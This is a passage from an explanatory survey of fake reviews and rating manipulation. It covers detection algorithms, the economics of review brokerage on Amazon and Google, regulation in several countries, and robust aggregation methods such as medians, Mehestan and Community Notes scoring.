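where $g^*$ is the density of the group that FRAUDAR finds. In a set of TripAdvisor reviews, 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 businesses could have written fewer than 2% of the possible reviews, or less than one per business. This calculation assumes that half of each business's reviews are fake. If the share is only 10%, the limit rises by about a third. The limit is looser on sites where honest users form dense groups of their own, such as fans of one author.

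Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR by adding 200 fake accounts and 200 products to 2,000 users and 2,000 products from Amazon. Once the fake accounts had reviewed an average of about eight of the 200 added products (4%), FRAUDAR's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.95 with every kind of camouflage. The test was easy in one respect, because fakes made up 9% of all accounts.

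They also ran it on 1.47 billion follower links collected from Twitter in 2009. It found a group of 4,031 accounts with 68% of the possible follower links to another 4,313. Labellers checked samples by hand without knowing which accounts the algorithm had picked. They judged 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of undetected accounts with similar numbers of followers. The algorithm found real fraud, but many of the accounts it picked out showed no visible sign of it.

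Attackers can evade detection by spreading their fake reviews across more accounts. If 500 accounts each review two of the 20 products, the products still receive 1,000 fake reviews, but with equal weights the density falls from 14 to 1.9. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) found FRAUDAR vulnerable to this tactic and cites a Weibo campaign in which 3 million accounts followed only 20 customers. The tactic needs far more accounts, so it suits attackers who can get them cheaply.

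Dense-group searches are still in commercial use. *Dupin* (2025) describes a parallel version developed with Grab, a delivery and payments company in Southeast Asia that needs results within seconds from graphs with billions of links. Each link is a transaction, and the search looks for small groups that trade repeatedly to collect coupons or rebates.

### Accounts acting in lockstep

Timing can separate fake groups from people who merely share tastes. If two accounts review the same three products, each choosing dates at random within a year, the chance that all three dates match is 1 in 365³, or about 1 in 49 million. CopyCatch (2013) looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly act on the same things at around the same time, which its developers call lockstep behaviour. *HoloScope* (2017) combines evidence of dense groups and sudden bursts of activity, and identified labelled accounts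 on Weibo more accurately than competing methods.

Honest people also post ratings at around the same time when a film opens or a game goes on sale, so a detector has to compare an account with others that responded to the same event. It will still have trouble with fan clubs, whose members use real accounts but rate on a shared schedule.

Patterns of shared activity can also indicate who controls which accounts. *Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) links reviewers of a Google Play app by what else they have both reviewed. It then repeatedly splits the graph where the links are weakest, until each remaining group is dense enough that one person probably controls it. This helps a platform tell independent fans from one promoter with many accounts, though it can't establish with certainty who controls any one account.

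### How many flagged accounts are fake

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many real users when fakes are rare. Suppose 1% of a site's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes but also flags 2% of real users. It would flag 9,500 fake accounts and 19,800 real ones.

| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 19,800 | 29,300 |

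Only about 32% of the flagged accounts are fake. If the attacker used 1,000 accounts, the 0.1% budget that Mao and colleagues allowed, the share would fall to 4.5%. For 90% of flagged accounts to be fake in the original example, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one real user in 900.

Detectors are more likely to wrongly flag real users with unusual tastes, like the enthusiast for obscure films whose RDMA was higher than a fake account's. Suppose these users make up 5% of real users, and a detector flags 20% of them but only about 1% of everyone else. It still wrongly flags only about 2% of real users overall. Deleting the unusual users' ratings also harms others who share their tastes, since a niche film may have only a handful of genuine ratings.

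The platform can narrow down the flagged accounts with a second test, such as a check for lockstep behaviour. If this test flags 90% of the remaining fakes and 2% of the remaining real users, it leaves 8,550 fakes and 396 real people, so about 96% of the accounts flagged by both tests are fake. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because a devoted fan may have unusual ratings and also post at the same time as other fans. The platform can also reduce the weight of doubtful ratings instead of removing them.

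### Attacks designed for concealment

Attacks that use few accounts and imitate real users make both kinds of error more likely. *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces STOP, a detector for such attacks. It describes each account by how active it is, how it rates popular and unpopular items, and how far its ratings differ from other people's. It links accounts that have rated at least 10 of the same items, and discards those that seem unlikely to be connected with an attack.

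A neural network then separates chance overlaps from meaningful ones, and long-term habits from short bursts. Finally, STOP represents each account as a point and draws two spheres around the same centre. It treats accounts between the spheres as normal. It flags accounts outside the larger sphere, and also those inside the smaller one because they are too typical.

Feng and colleagues tested STOP on 450 simulated attack sets, made from three rating datasets and seven attack methods. They compared it with five other detectors: CNN-BAG, which combines 15 neural networks; CoDetector, which uses each account's factors; DegreeSAD, which checks how popular an account's chosen items are; FAP, which spreads suspicion through the graph from a few starting accounts; and GAD, a graph neural network. The table shows the results for 60 fake accounts, built with the optimised attack RevAdv, among 5,950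 MovieLens users. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real users wrongly flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-BAG | 100% | 7.4% | about 12% |
| GAD | 100% | 1.7% | about 37% |
| CoDetector | 87.1% | 1.2% | about 42% |
| FAP | 34.9% | 0.6% | about 37% |
| DegreeSAD | 19.3% | 0.8% | about 20% |
| STOP | 100% | 0.0% | above 95% |

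At worst, CNN-BAG flagged 12.5% of real users as fake. STOP caught nearly every fake account in most tests and rarely flagged more than 0.5% of real users.

STOP sometimes missed every fake account when there were very few. With three fakes in a set of 2,848 users from the Chinese site Douban, it missed all of them in four of the nine attacks tested. With six, it missed them all in one attack, and with ten it caught every fake. Feng and colleagues argue that attacks this small cannot do substantial damage, because the recommender's overall hit ratio barely changed. But an attack can promote a single item without changing the overall hit ratio much, and Mao and colleagues had some success attacking with only five accounts, so the attacks STOP missed may still have worked on a small scale.

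Detection also depends on the settings. In a test with about six fake accounts, STOP caught five when one threshold was 0.45 or lower, and none when the threshold was above 0.5. Feng and colleagues set it to 0.5. They could choose well because they knew which accounts were fake, but an operator facing an unknown attack would not have that information.

### Why high scores may not carry over

Nearly all these scores come from attacks that researchers simulated. Researchers may train and test a supervised detector on profiles from the same program, so it can learn patterns specific to that program instead of what fake accounts have in common. A real attacker can use a different method and change it after seeing which accounts the platform removes. A review by the same group, *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (2026), adds that researchers have not yet systematically matched defences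 to the characteristics of attacks.

Researchers who simulate attacks also assume that the original ratings are honest. If a public data set already contains fake accounts, a detector's correct detections of them are counted as false alarms, and a detector trained on the data is trained to classify them as normal. Feng and colleagues call this assumption questionable in their own work.

Labelled data from real attacks would solve part of the problem, but it is rare. *Meet trick with trick* describes another detector for small, concealed attacks and notes that little prior knowledge is available in real settings. *Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* reports finding several groups on Amazon's Chinese site, but it had no reliable labels.

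Feng and colleagues had the same difficulty when they applied STOP to four sets of real reviews from Amazon, the restaurant site Dianping and the retailer JD. It flagged 43 of about 1.07 million accounts. One belonged to someone who had rated 22 books, 14 of them with full marks. The reader wrote short comments such as "I like this book" and gave one low rating, with the remark "Wish for a better ending". Feng and colleagues saw a contradiction between the bland praise and the regretful criticism, but many honest readers write this way. The researchers acknowledge that there may be innocent explanations and that a final judgement requires the platform's own logs.

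The small number of flagged accounts is equally hard to interpret, because fake accounts may be rare in these data, or STOP may have missed most of them because they do not resemble the simulated ones. Checking a sample of flagged accounts by hand, as Hooi and colleagues did on Twitter, gives an estimate of precision. Estimating recall is much harder, because it also requires finding the fakes among the accounts the detector passed as genuine.

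## Fake reviews on real platforms

Outsiders can study fake reviews more easily than most data poisoning because sellers have to advertise for reviewers, and many do so in Facebook groups and chat channels that researchers and regulators can join. Unlike in most laboratory attacks, many of the accounts belong to real people. On Amazon, these people usually buy the product before they review it.

### How the trade works

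*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes how review brokerage, the trade in fake reviews, works on Amazon and Google Maps. Some sellers recruit reviewers themselves on sites such as Facebook, offering a free product or a commission for a five-star review. Others pay a specialised website that coordinates people or bots to post the reviews.

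In September 2026, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore announced its largest fake-review investigation to date. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), the director of a company called Reputifly had supplied about 100 businesses. The customers included funeral services, security firms, hair studios and restaurants. The service worked as follows:

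1. A business bought a package of reviews for between S$139 and S$219.
2. Generative AI wrote the reviews in varied styles, with local details. An online dashboard drew on the business's existing four- and five-star Google reviews to make the new ones specific.
3. The business could edit the text.
4. People recruited through the messaging app Telegram posted the text and rating for a payment.
5. If a platform removed some of the reviews, the provider replaced them, up to 30% of the number bought.

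The laboratory attack Agent4SR also uses a language model to write reviews, but the model has to predict what a customer would mention. The Singapore provider could take those details from real customers. The replacement offer suggests that the provider expected some reviews to be removed, but the offer was capped, so it is poor evidence of how many were.

### What a fake review costs

On Amazon, the reviewer typically pays full price for the product, posts a five-star review and then receives a refund through PayPal. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, found that about 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. Without a commission, the number of extra genuine sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review is

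$$Q = \frac{1 - m + \tau + f + c}{m - c}$$

where $m$ is the share of the price left after production costs, $\tau$ is sales tax (6.56%), $f$ is PayPal's fee (2.9%) and $c$ is Amazon's commission (8% or 15% for most products).

Suppose a product sells for $25, costs $15 to make and falls in the 8% category. One fake review costs the seller about $19.40, and each genuine sale earns $8, so the seller recovers the cost of the review after 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, it takes 8.1 extra sales. With a margin of about 63%, one extra sale is enough. Sellers of products that are cheap to make therefore have the most to gain, although the formula leaves out the risk of punishment.

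Demoting a rival's product is more expensive than promoting one's own because the attacker pays the rival's full price and gets none of it back. The benefit is also spread across all the products that compete with the rival. In a later study of the same market, *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) saw sellers buy only positive reviews.

Fake negative reviews are cheaper on sites where the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026), a Google announcement, describes scammers who demand payment to remove fake one-star reviews. Attempts to demote a product can also backfire, as happened in one of Lam and Riedl's experiments. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) found that fake negative reviews pushed apps higher in Apple's App Store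 charts, possibly because activity of any kind raises an app's rank.

### Ratings and sales on Amazon

For the 2021 study, He and colleagues sent research assistants into Facebook groups every week from October 2019 to June 2020. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 active groups, with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews each. Some sellers and reviewers belonged to several groups, so these figures overstate the size of the market. The assistants picked posts roughly at random, found the products on Amazon, and noted when each seller started and stopped recruiting. The researchers then compared the resulting sample of about 1,500 products with 2,714 competing ones.

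Most of the products were neither new nor badly rated. The median product had been on sale for about five months and had 45 reviews. The products averaged 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for a wider set of competitors, though earlier fake reviews may have raised the products' average.

Once recruiting began, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled, and the average new rating rose by about 0.11 stars. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The ratings fell back within two to four weeks, and sales dropped after the recruiting stopped. The products had also moved up in Amazon's search results, and they kept most of that gain for at least two months after the last recruiting post.

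Sellers often cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so these changes cannot be attributed to fake reviews alone. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews, which helped to separate the effects. Sellers who happened to start recruiting reviewers around that date gained few or no extra reviews. He et al. identified 74 products from such sellers and compared them with similar products whose sellers had recruited at other times.

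The comparison used Amazon's sales rank, in which a lower number means more sales. The rank number rose by about 22% for the products caught in the purge and fell by about 16% for the others. The ratio of the two changes is 1.22/0.84, or about 1.45, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.16 to 1.83. This is good evidence that fake reviews increase sales, but the 45% difference is in rank, not units sold.

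When the researchers pretended that the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the gap disappeared. However, the purge coincided with the first pandemic shutdowns in the United States. The analysis controls for events that affected all products equally in a given week, but not for any that affected these 74 differently.

After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose. Among products listed for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than 20% of new ratings were one-star two months after it ended. Some economists have argued that fake reviews could work like advertising, since a seller with a good new product might buy a few to get noticed and then earn genuine praise, but in that case ratings should not have fallen.

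The share of one-star reviews rose partly because the fake five-star reviews stopped. But average ratings also ended up lower than when recruiting began, which suggests that many buyers were disappointed. Some may have rated the product harshly to correct an average they thought was too high.

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of these products' reviews. The median recruiting campaign lasted six days and the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared, so most sellers had finished their campaign before Amazon deleted the reviews.

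### When a platform exposes the buyer

Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, puts a prominent "Consumer Alert" on the page of a business that it suspects of manipulating reviews, usually for about 90 days. The alert tells shoppers about the suspected cheating, which deleting a review does not. George Mason University (2026) announced in August that Yi Cao, an accounting professor there, had calculated how much getting caught hurts a business. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that, according to the research, using fake positive reviews can damage a business's reputation and consumers' trust in it.

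The George Mason study does not contradict the Amazon results, because it covers businesses that Yelp publicly identified and so cannot show that fake reviews hurt a business that goes undetected. On Amazon, sellers lost many of their reviews but apparently kept their improved search positions. Whether buying reviews pays therefore depends on how likely the platform is to catch the seller, how soon, and whether it tells customers.

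Public warnings may also help the platform. In laboratory experiments cited by He and colleagues, flagging fake reviews but leaving them visible could increase people's trust in a site.

Platforms have mixed incentives to remove fake reviews. Osborne notes that Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving them up, but it has made no finding against the company. *Misinformation and Mistrust* combines data on Amazon products that bought reviews with a survey of how many reviews shoppers believe are fake. In its simulations, fake reviews make consumers worse off, move sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones, and ultimately harm Amazon. But UCLA Anderson Review, which summarises the research, adds that Amazon's revenue would in theory be highest if there were many fake reviews and shoppers believed them. The platform loses when shoppers stop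 trusting reviews, which may happen long after the extra sales.

### What removal figures leave out

The review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026), which covers the company's annual transparency report. Automated systems caught more than 90% of the fake reviews, which made up 11% of the 70 million reviews the site received. In 2024, it removed 4.5 million.

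Samantaray reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million reviews on Maps in 2025 and published more than 1 billion. Google also restricted more than 782,000 accounts and removed over 13 million fake business profiles. The 292 million figure includes all reviews that broke Google's policies, including for reasons such as offensive language, so it is not a count of fake reviews and is not comparable with Trustpilot's figure.

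These totals don't show how common fake reviews are. The number a platform removes, $R$, is

$$R = rF + wG$$

where $F$ is the number of fake reviews, $r$ is the share of them that the platform catches, $G$ is the number of genuine reviews, and $w$ is the share of those that it removes by mistake. The platform publishes $R$, but outsiders know none of the other four values. Trustpilot's 7.8 million removals could fit very different situations:

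| | Few fakes, most caught | Many fakes, about half caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews among the 70 million | 7 million | 14 million |
| Share of fakes caught | 95% | 55% |
| Share of genuine reviews removed | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Total removed | 7.8 million | 7.8 million |
| Fakes still on the site | 0.35 million | 6.3 million |

A rise in removals could mean that there are more fakes, that detection has improved, or that the platform has become stricter with everyone. According to TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI*, Trustpilot credited better systems for a 53% increase in automatic removals in 2024.

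One way to learn about $r$ is to submit reviews that are known to be fake, as the British consumer organisation Which? did. Its *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* describes hiring brokers and getting fake reviews onto Google for a business that did not exist, although Google had said that it scans every review before publication. The test proves that some fakes get through, but it used too few reviews to estimate what share.

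### Judging a review by its wording

Most detection research uses machine learning to identify fake reviews from their text, star ratings and "helpful" votes. He and colleagues (2022) describe where earlier researchers got their labelled training examples. Some used fake reviews written for an experiment, which may not resemble those that sellers buy. Others used reviews that a platform had filtered out. A classifier trained on these learns to imitate the platform's filter and gets no examples of the fakes that the filter misses.

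A common way to turn text into numbers is TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document but rare in the rest:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = n_{w,d}\,\ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Here $n_{w,d}$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in document $d$, $N$ is the number of documents, and $N_w$ is the number that contain $w$. With 4,000 documents, a word found in all of them has a weight of zero, while each use of a word found in only 40 counts as ln(100), or about 4.6. Reviewers can defeat this kind of classifier by changing their vocabulary, and a language model makes that easy.

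People are not reliable judges of fake reviews either. In five experiments between 2018 and 2023, Dezhi Yin and two colleagues asked participants to classify reviews as real or fake. Participants showed a "truth bias", a tendency to believe information unless there is strong evidence against it (University of South Florida, 2025). This may help explain why Osborne considers awareness campaigns of little use against fake reviews.

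Machine-written fake reviews are harder to detect. Some in Singapore were deliberately written to describe initial doubts before turning to praise, which made them seem more authentic. Detection algorithms struggled with Agent4SR's simulated reviewers even though the algorithms judged whole accounts, which provide more evidence than the text of a single review.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not be enough to identify fake reviews, because an honest customer may use a language model to improve their grammar and a paid reviewer may write every word themselves. The signs of effort that readers often trust are also misleading. The reviews that Amazon later deleted were longer on average than those it kept, had more photos, and were slightly more likely to come from a verified purchase (98% compared with 96%).

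### Products that share reviewers

Rewording a fake review is easy, but finding another person willing to post it takes time and money. Sellers who buy reviews recruit from groups much smaller than Amazon's millions of customers, so the same reviewers keep turning up on their products. Few reviewers of an ordinary product have reviewed the same other products.

He and colleagues used this to identify the products that buy reviews, without having to decide which individual reviews are fake. They linked two products if the same person had reviewed both, then measured each product's position in the resulting network. The most informative measure was the clustering coefficient:

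$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i - 1)}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of products linked to product $i$, and $e_i$ is the number of links among those products. A product linked to 10 others has 45 pairs of neighbours. If 27 of the pairs also share reviewers, its coefficient is 0.6. Another useful measure, eigenvector centrality, is high for a product that shares reviewers with other products that also score highly.

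The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of the products and tested them on the rest. In the table, AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen product whose seller bought fake reviews higher than a randomly chosen one from the comparison group.

| Information used | Buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 79.7% | 16.1% | 0.890 |
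| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 74.8% | 14.2% | 0.874 |
| Review text | 55.9% | 7.1% | 0.857 |
| Images | 34.3% | 20.8% | 0.592 |
| All of these | 83.2% | 11.9% | 0.932 |

Among the classifiers that used a single kind of information, the network classifier caught the most products with purchased reviews, and it did almost as well with just two measures. But the text classifier wrongly flagged fewer products. If only 5% of products had purchased reviews, about 21% of those flagged by the network classifier would actually have them, compared with about 29% for the text classifier. Sellers may have bought reviews for some of the "wrongly flagged" products in places the researchers did not watch.

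They then sorted all of the roughly 65,000 products in Amazon's Home & Kitchen category into 20 clusters without labels. Two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those suspected of buying fake reviews. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had no list of actual buyers to check against. Their own classifier had picked out the suspects, and it relied heavily on the same network measures.

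In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used public data to identify 92.2% of the reviewers known from other evidence to have been recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had also appeared in Facebook recruiting groups. Applied to Amazon reviews from 2023, the method places nearly 20% of five-star reviews within structures that suggest coordinated recruitment. These reviews are not necessarily all fake, since an honest customer can review a product during a campaign.

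Network evidence will probably stay useful longer than clues in the wording while willing reviewers are scarce, because sellers can hide the pattern only by recruiting many more people. It is less useful for catching a local business that buys a handful of Google reviews, because a few reviews create few links.

A platform also has to decide what to do with a seller suspected of buying fake reviews. Bans carry the risk Bursztein warned about, that attackers will get innocent people penalised. Sherry He and colleagues suggest making suspected products less visible in search results, which removes the profit from cheating and does less harm when the suspicion is wrong.

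### Laws and enforcement

The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against fake reviews in August 2024 (Localogy, *FTC Officially Bans Fake Reviews*, 2024). The rule also forbids paying for a review on condition that it is positive or negative, such as offering a refund for a five-star review.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans commissioning or posting fake or misleading reviews, according to the law firm Travers Smith. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), says these practices have automatically counted as unfair since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority has checked more than 100 sites that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes. Google had already agreed in January 2025 to improve its processes and penalise businesses that benefit from fake reviews.

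In the European Union, changes to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive that took effect in May 2022 forbid traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews. They also must not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check.

In the Singapore case, 45 of the 47 businesses in the first phase admitted buying reviews. They must find and remove the fakes, report their progress to the regulator, and display a public apology for six months on their websites, social media accounts and premises. Two refused the regulator's terms and remain under investigation. The provider agreed to stop and must also publish an apology.

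Regulators can reach local firms like these more easily than sellers abroad. In the 2021 Amazon study, He and colleagues found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. Osborne therefore wants regulators to put more of the burden on platforms. She would require review sites to detect fakes and penalise those responsible. She would also require social media companies to restrict searches for recruiting groups and vet their advertisers more carefully.

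## Aggregation and training that tolerate false ratings

Detection and enforcement miss some fake reviews, so a platform also needs methods that give reasonable results even when some ratings are false. Robust aggregation combines many inputs so that a minority of false ones can change the result only a little. Its simplest use is scoring a single item, but researchers have applied similar ideas to training whole recommenders.

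### Means, medians and trimming

Suppose ten honest people rate a product. Two give it 2 stars, six give it 3 and two give it 4. A seller then adds fake five-star ratings. The table compares the mean, the median and a trimmed mean, which here drops the four highest and four lowest ratings before averaging the rest.

| Ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 honest | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
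| 10 honest, 4 fake | 3.57 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 10 honest, 11 fake | 4.05 | 4.23 | 5 |

Four fake ratings raise the mean by more than half a star but don't change the median. The trimmed mean drops all four fakes but still rises, because it also drops the four lowest honest ratings. Once most of the ratings are fake, the median does worse than the mean.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of false inputs that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far, or to the end of its scale. For a median it is one half. For a trimmed mean it is roughly the share trimmed from each end (4 of 14, or 29%, in the second row), because any fakes beyond that share survive the trimming. For a mean it is practically zero when nothing limits the size of an input, as with play counts, because one false input is enough. A star scale limits how far one false rating can move the mean.

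The relevant measure is the share of a single item's ratings that are false. An attacker with 1% of a site's accounts can easily supply most of the ratings for an obscure product.

A high breakdown point is also less useful when honest people disagree. If six people give a product one star and five give it five stars, the median is 1. Two fake five-star ratings raise it to 5, while the mean rises only from 2.8 to 3.2. A minority of fakes cannot push a median outside the range of the honest ratings, but here that range is the whole scale. Medians are also too coarse to rank many products against each other. On a site where most products average above four stars, a large number would have a median of exactly 5.

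### Rewarding honest ratings

Medians also remove one reason for users to exaggerate. Suppose an eleventh person thinks the product in the example deserves 4 stars and wants its score as close to 4 as possible. If the site shows the mean, an honest rating brings it to 3.09 and a five-star rating brings it to 3.18, so exaggerating gets the score closer to 4. If the site shows the median, the score is 3 either way. Someone whose opinion is above the median can move it only by giving a rating below it, which moves the score away from their opinion.

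The median is therefore strategyproof. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, credit this result to Moulin (1980) and note that it holds even for groups that coordinate. The result requires an odd number of votes. If two people rate an item 3 and 5, a site would normally show the midpoint, 4, and the person who thinks it deserves a 3 can get that score by reporting 1. Moulin solved this by adding a fictitious vote.

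Strategyproofness ensures only that an account gains nothing by reporting something other than what its owner wants, so a seller who wants five stars can still open more accounts.

The picture changes when people rate several things at once, such as a restaurant's food and its service. Each opinion is then a point, $\theta_v$, and the usual extension of the median is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the opinions:

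$$\arg\min_z \sum_v \|z - \theta_v\|$$

Every voter in effect pulls the result towards their own opinion with the same force, however far away that opinion is, so a colluding minority cannot put the result wherever it likes.

But voters can still gain by misreporting, because a false opinion changes the direction of their pull. In a three-voter example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a voter who is honest ends up about 15% further from their preferred result than if they had told the best lie. They also prove that no fixed limit on this gain holds for every set of votes, although the worst cases require the voter's real opinion to lie in a very precise spot. With many voters whose opinions follow a smooth distribution, the gain has a limit that depends on the distribution.

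The incentive to lie is stronger when opinion is polarised on a question the voter cares about. If diners disagree sharply about the food and mildly about the service, a strategic diner does best by reporting an opinion closer to the line along which the others disagree. If everyone does this, the votes become more polarised and the incentive grows. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose rescaling the dimensions before taking the median, which weakens the pull along the polarised dimensions.

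### Limiting each voter's effect

On a large site, many items have no honest ratings, so a single fake rating determines both the mean and the median. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by requiring that removing any one voter change each item's score by at most a chosen amount, $L$. Then $F$ malicious voters can change a score by at most $F \times L$, however few honest people have voted.

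Neither the mean nor the median meets this requirement. A modified median does:

$$\arg\min_z\ \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n|$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary median of the votes $\theta_n$. The first term pulls the score towards zero, the default for an item with no votes.

Suppose 0 is neutral, +2 is the best possible score and $L$ is 0.1. Four fake votes of +2 on an item with no other votes give it a score of 0.4, whereas an ordinary median would give it +2. If ten honest people have rated the item −1, the same four fakes raise its score from −1 to −0.6. If twenty honest people have rated it −1, the score stays at −1. The drawback is that four sincere fans of a new item can't raise its score above 0.4 either.

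Voters also use scales differently. Three stars from someone who rarely gives more may mean the same as five from someone else. Allouah and colleagues' full algorithm, Mehestan, first stretches each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then compares voters who have scored the same items, estimates how to stretch and shift each person's scores to fit a common scale, and takes the modified median. Malicious voters could distort the common scale as well as the final scores, so Mehestan limits their effect at each step to keep their total effect within $L$.

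They tested it in simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, in which honest voters scored about 8% of the items and malicious voters scored all of them. Setting $L$ to 0.1 made the results more resistant to malicious votes but slightly reduced accuracy when everyone was honest. Without the limit, Mehestan did poorly under attack. When honest votes were very sparse, it did worse than a simple median of rescaled scores, because too few voters had scored the same items.

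A smaller $L$ gives more protection but requires more participation. Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers a unanimous ranking if every item has more than

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two items' true scores}}{\text{smallest such gap}}\right)^2$$

votes. For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, the ratio is 4, so with $L$ at 0.1 the guarantee needs about 1,280 votes per item. Fewer may be enough in practice, but few items on any site have that many.

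A limit per voter is also less effective if the platform can't stop an attacker from creating many accounts. The theory allows fractional votes, so a platform could reduce an unverified account's influence by giving it a tenth of a vote.

### Requiring agreement across groups

On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so fake support from one side should have little effect. Meta has adopted the same algorithm.

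The system uses matrix factorisation with a single factor:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A recommender would use the whole formula to predict whether user $u$ will like note $n$. Community Notes uses only $i_n$, the part of a note's support that neither the raters' generosity ($i_u$) nor their viewpoint ($f_u$) explains. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gaming Consensus* that finding $f_n$ and $i_n$ amounts to plotting a note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints and fitting a line. The slope is $f_n$ and the height at the centre is $i_n$.

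Suppose 30 raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 all find a note helpful (1), and 10 with a viewpoint of +0.5 all find it unhelpful (0). The note's average rating is 0.75, but the line fitted to these ratings has a height of 0.5 at the centre, where the viewpoint is 0. If three quarters of each group had found the note helpful, both the average and the height at the centre would be 0.75.

A note needs an $i_n$ of at least 0.40. Training also penalises large values of $i_n$, and Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that this has the same effect as starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero. If $\bar r$ is the average of a note's $k$ ratings after adjusting for the raters' generosity and viewpoint, the condition becomes

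$$\bar r \ge 0.40\left(1 + \frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

To be published, a note with 10 ratings needs an average of 0.76, while one with 100 needs only 0.44. The higher threshold makes it harder to publish a note with a handful of fake ratings, but also delays good notes. X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte found that a third of the 529,847 unpublished notes that had passed the other main checks would qualify if they received enough further ratings like those they already had.

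Coordinated raters can still defeat the core formula in simulations. Selvam and colleagues, a group from Stanford and X, used real ratings up to January 2025 to calculate how many extra ratings from accounts that appeared to hold different views would push a note over the threshold. Among notes with below-median scores and at least 10 ratings, fewer than 10 extra ratings were enough for up to 10.7%. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be published with so few.

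These figures cover only the formula, but X also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and a published note attracts further ratings that may remove it. In response to the study, X added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden. Attackers cannot choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked a random 1% of accounts, they would need about 100 times as many.

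Attackers can also suppress helpful notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Some raters coordinated to mark one side's helpful notes as unhelpful. When they made up about 20% of raters, almost no helpful notes from that side appeared, while the other side's notes were unaffected. Where raters were already polarised or preferred to rate their own side's notes, as few as 5% could be enough.

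X's code includes a filter that discards raters who agree with the final outcome less than two thirds of the time. In a version of the simulation without coordination, the filter removed most of the bad raters as long as they made up less than about 12% of the population. Above that share, the bad raters determined the outcome themselves, so the filter no longer classed them as unreliable.

X had about 1.15 million raters in 2025, so 5% would be roughly 58,000 accounts. A campaign of that size would be large, though a smaller group could dominate the ratings on one subject. Even with no bad raters, the simulated algorithm left more than 30% of helpful notes unpublished, so manipulation would add to an existing problem. According to Laprevotte, Meta concluded that its own version was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

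Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. The rule caps the weight of each rating and publishes a note only if it would still qualify after one more opposing rating of maximum weight. In a test on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026, it published 75.4% of the notes that X had published, typically 0.9 hours sooner. It also published 35,945 notes that X had not, and a sample of raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system published. Requiring a note to withstand an extra opposing rating protects against suppression, but it does not limit what a group of false supporters could achieve.

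### Matrix factorisation that limits large errors

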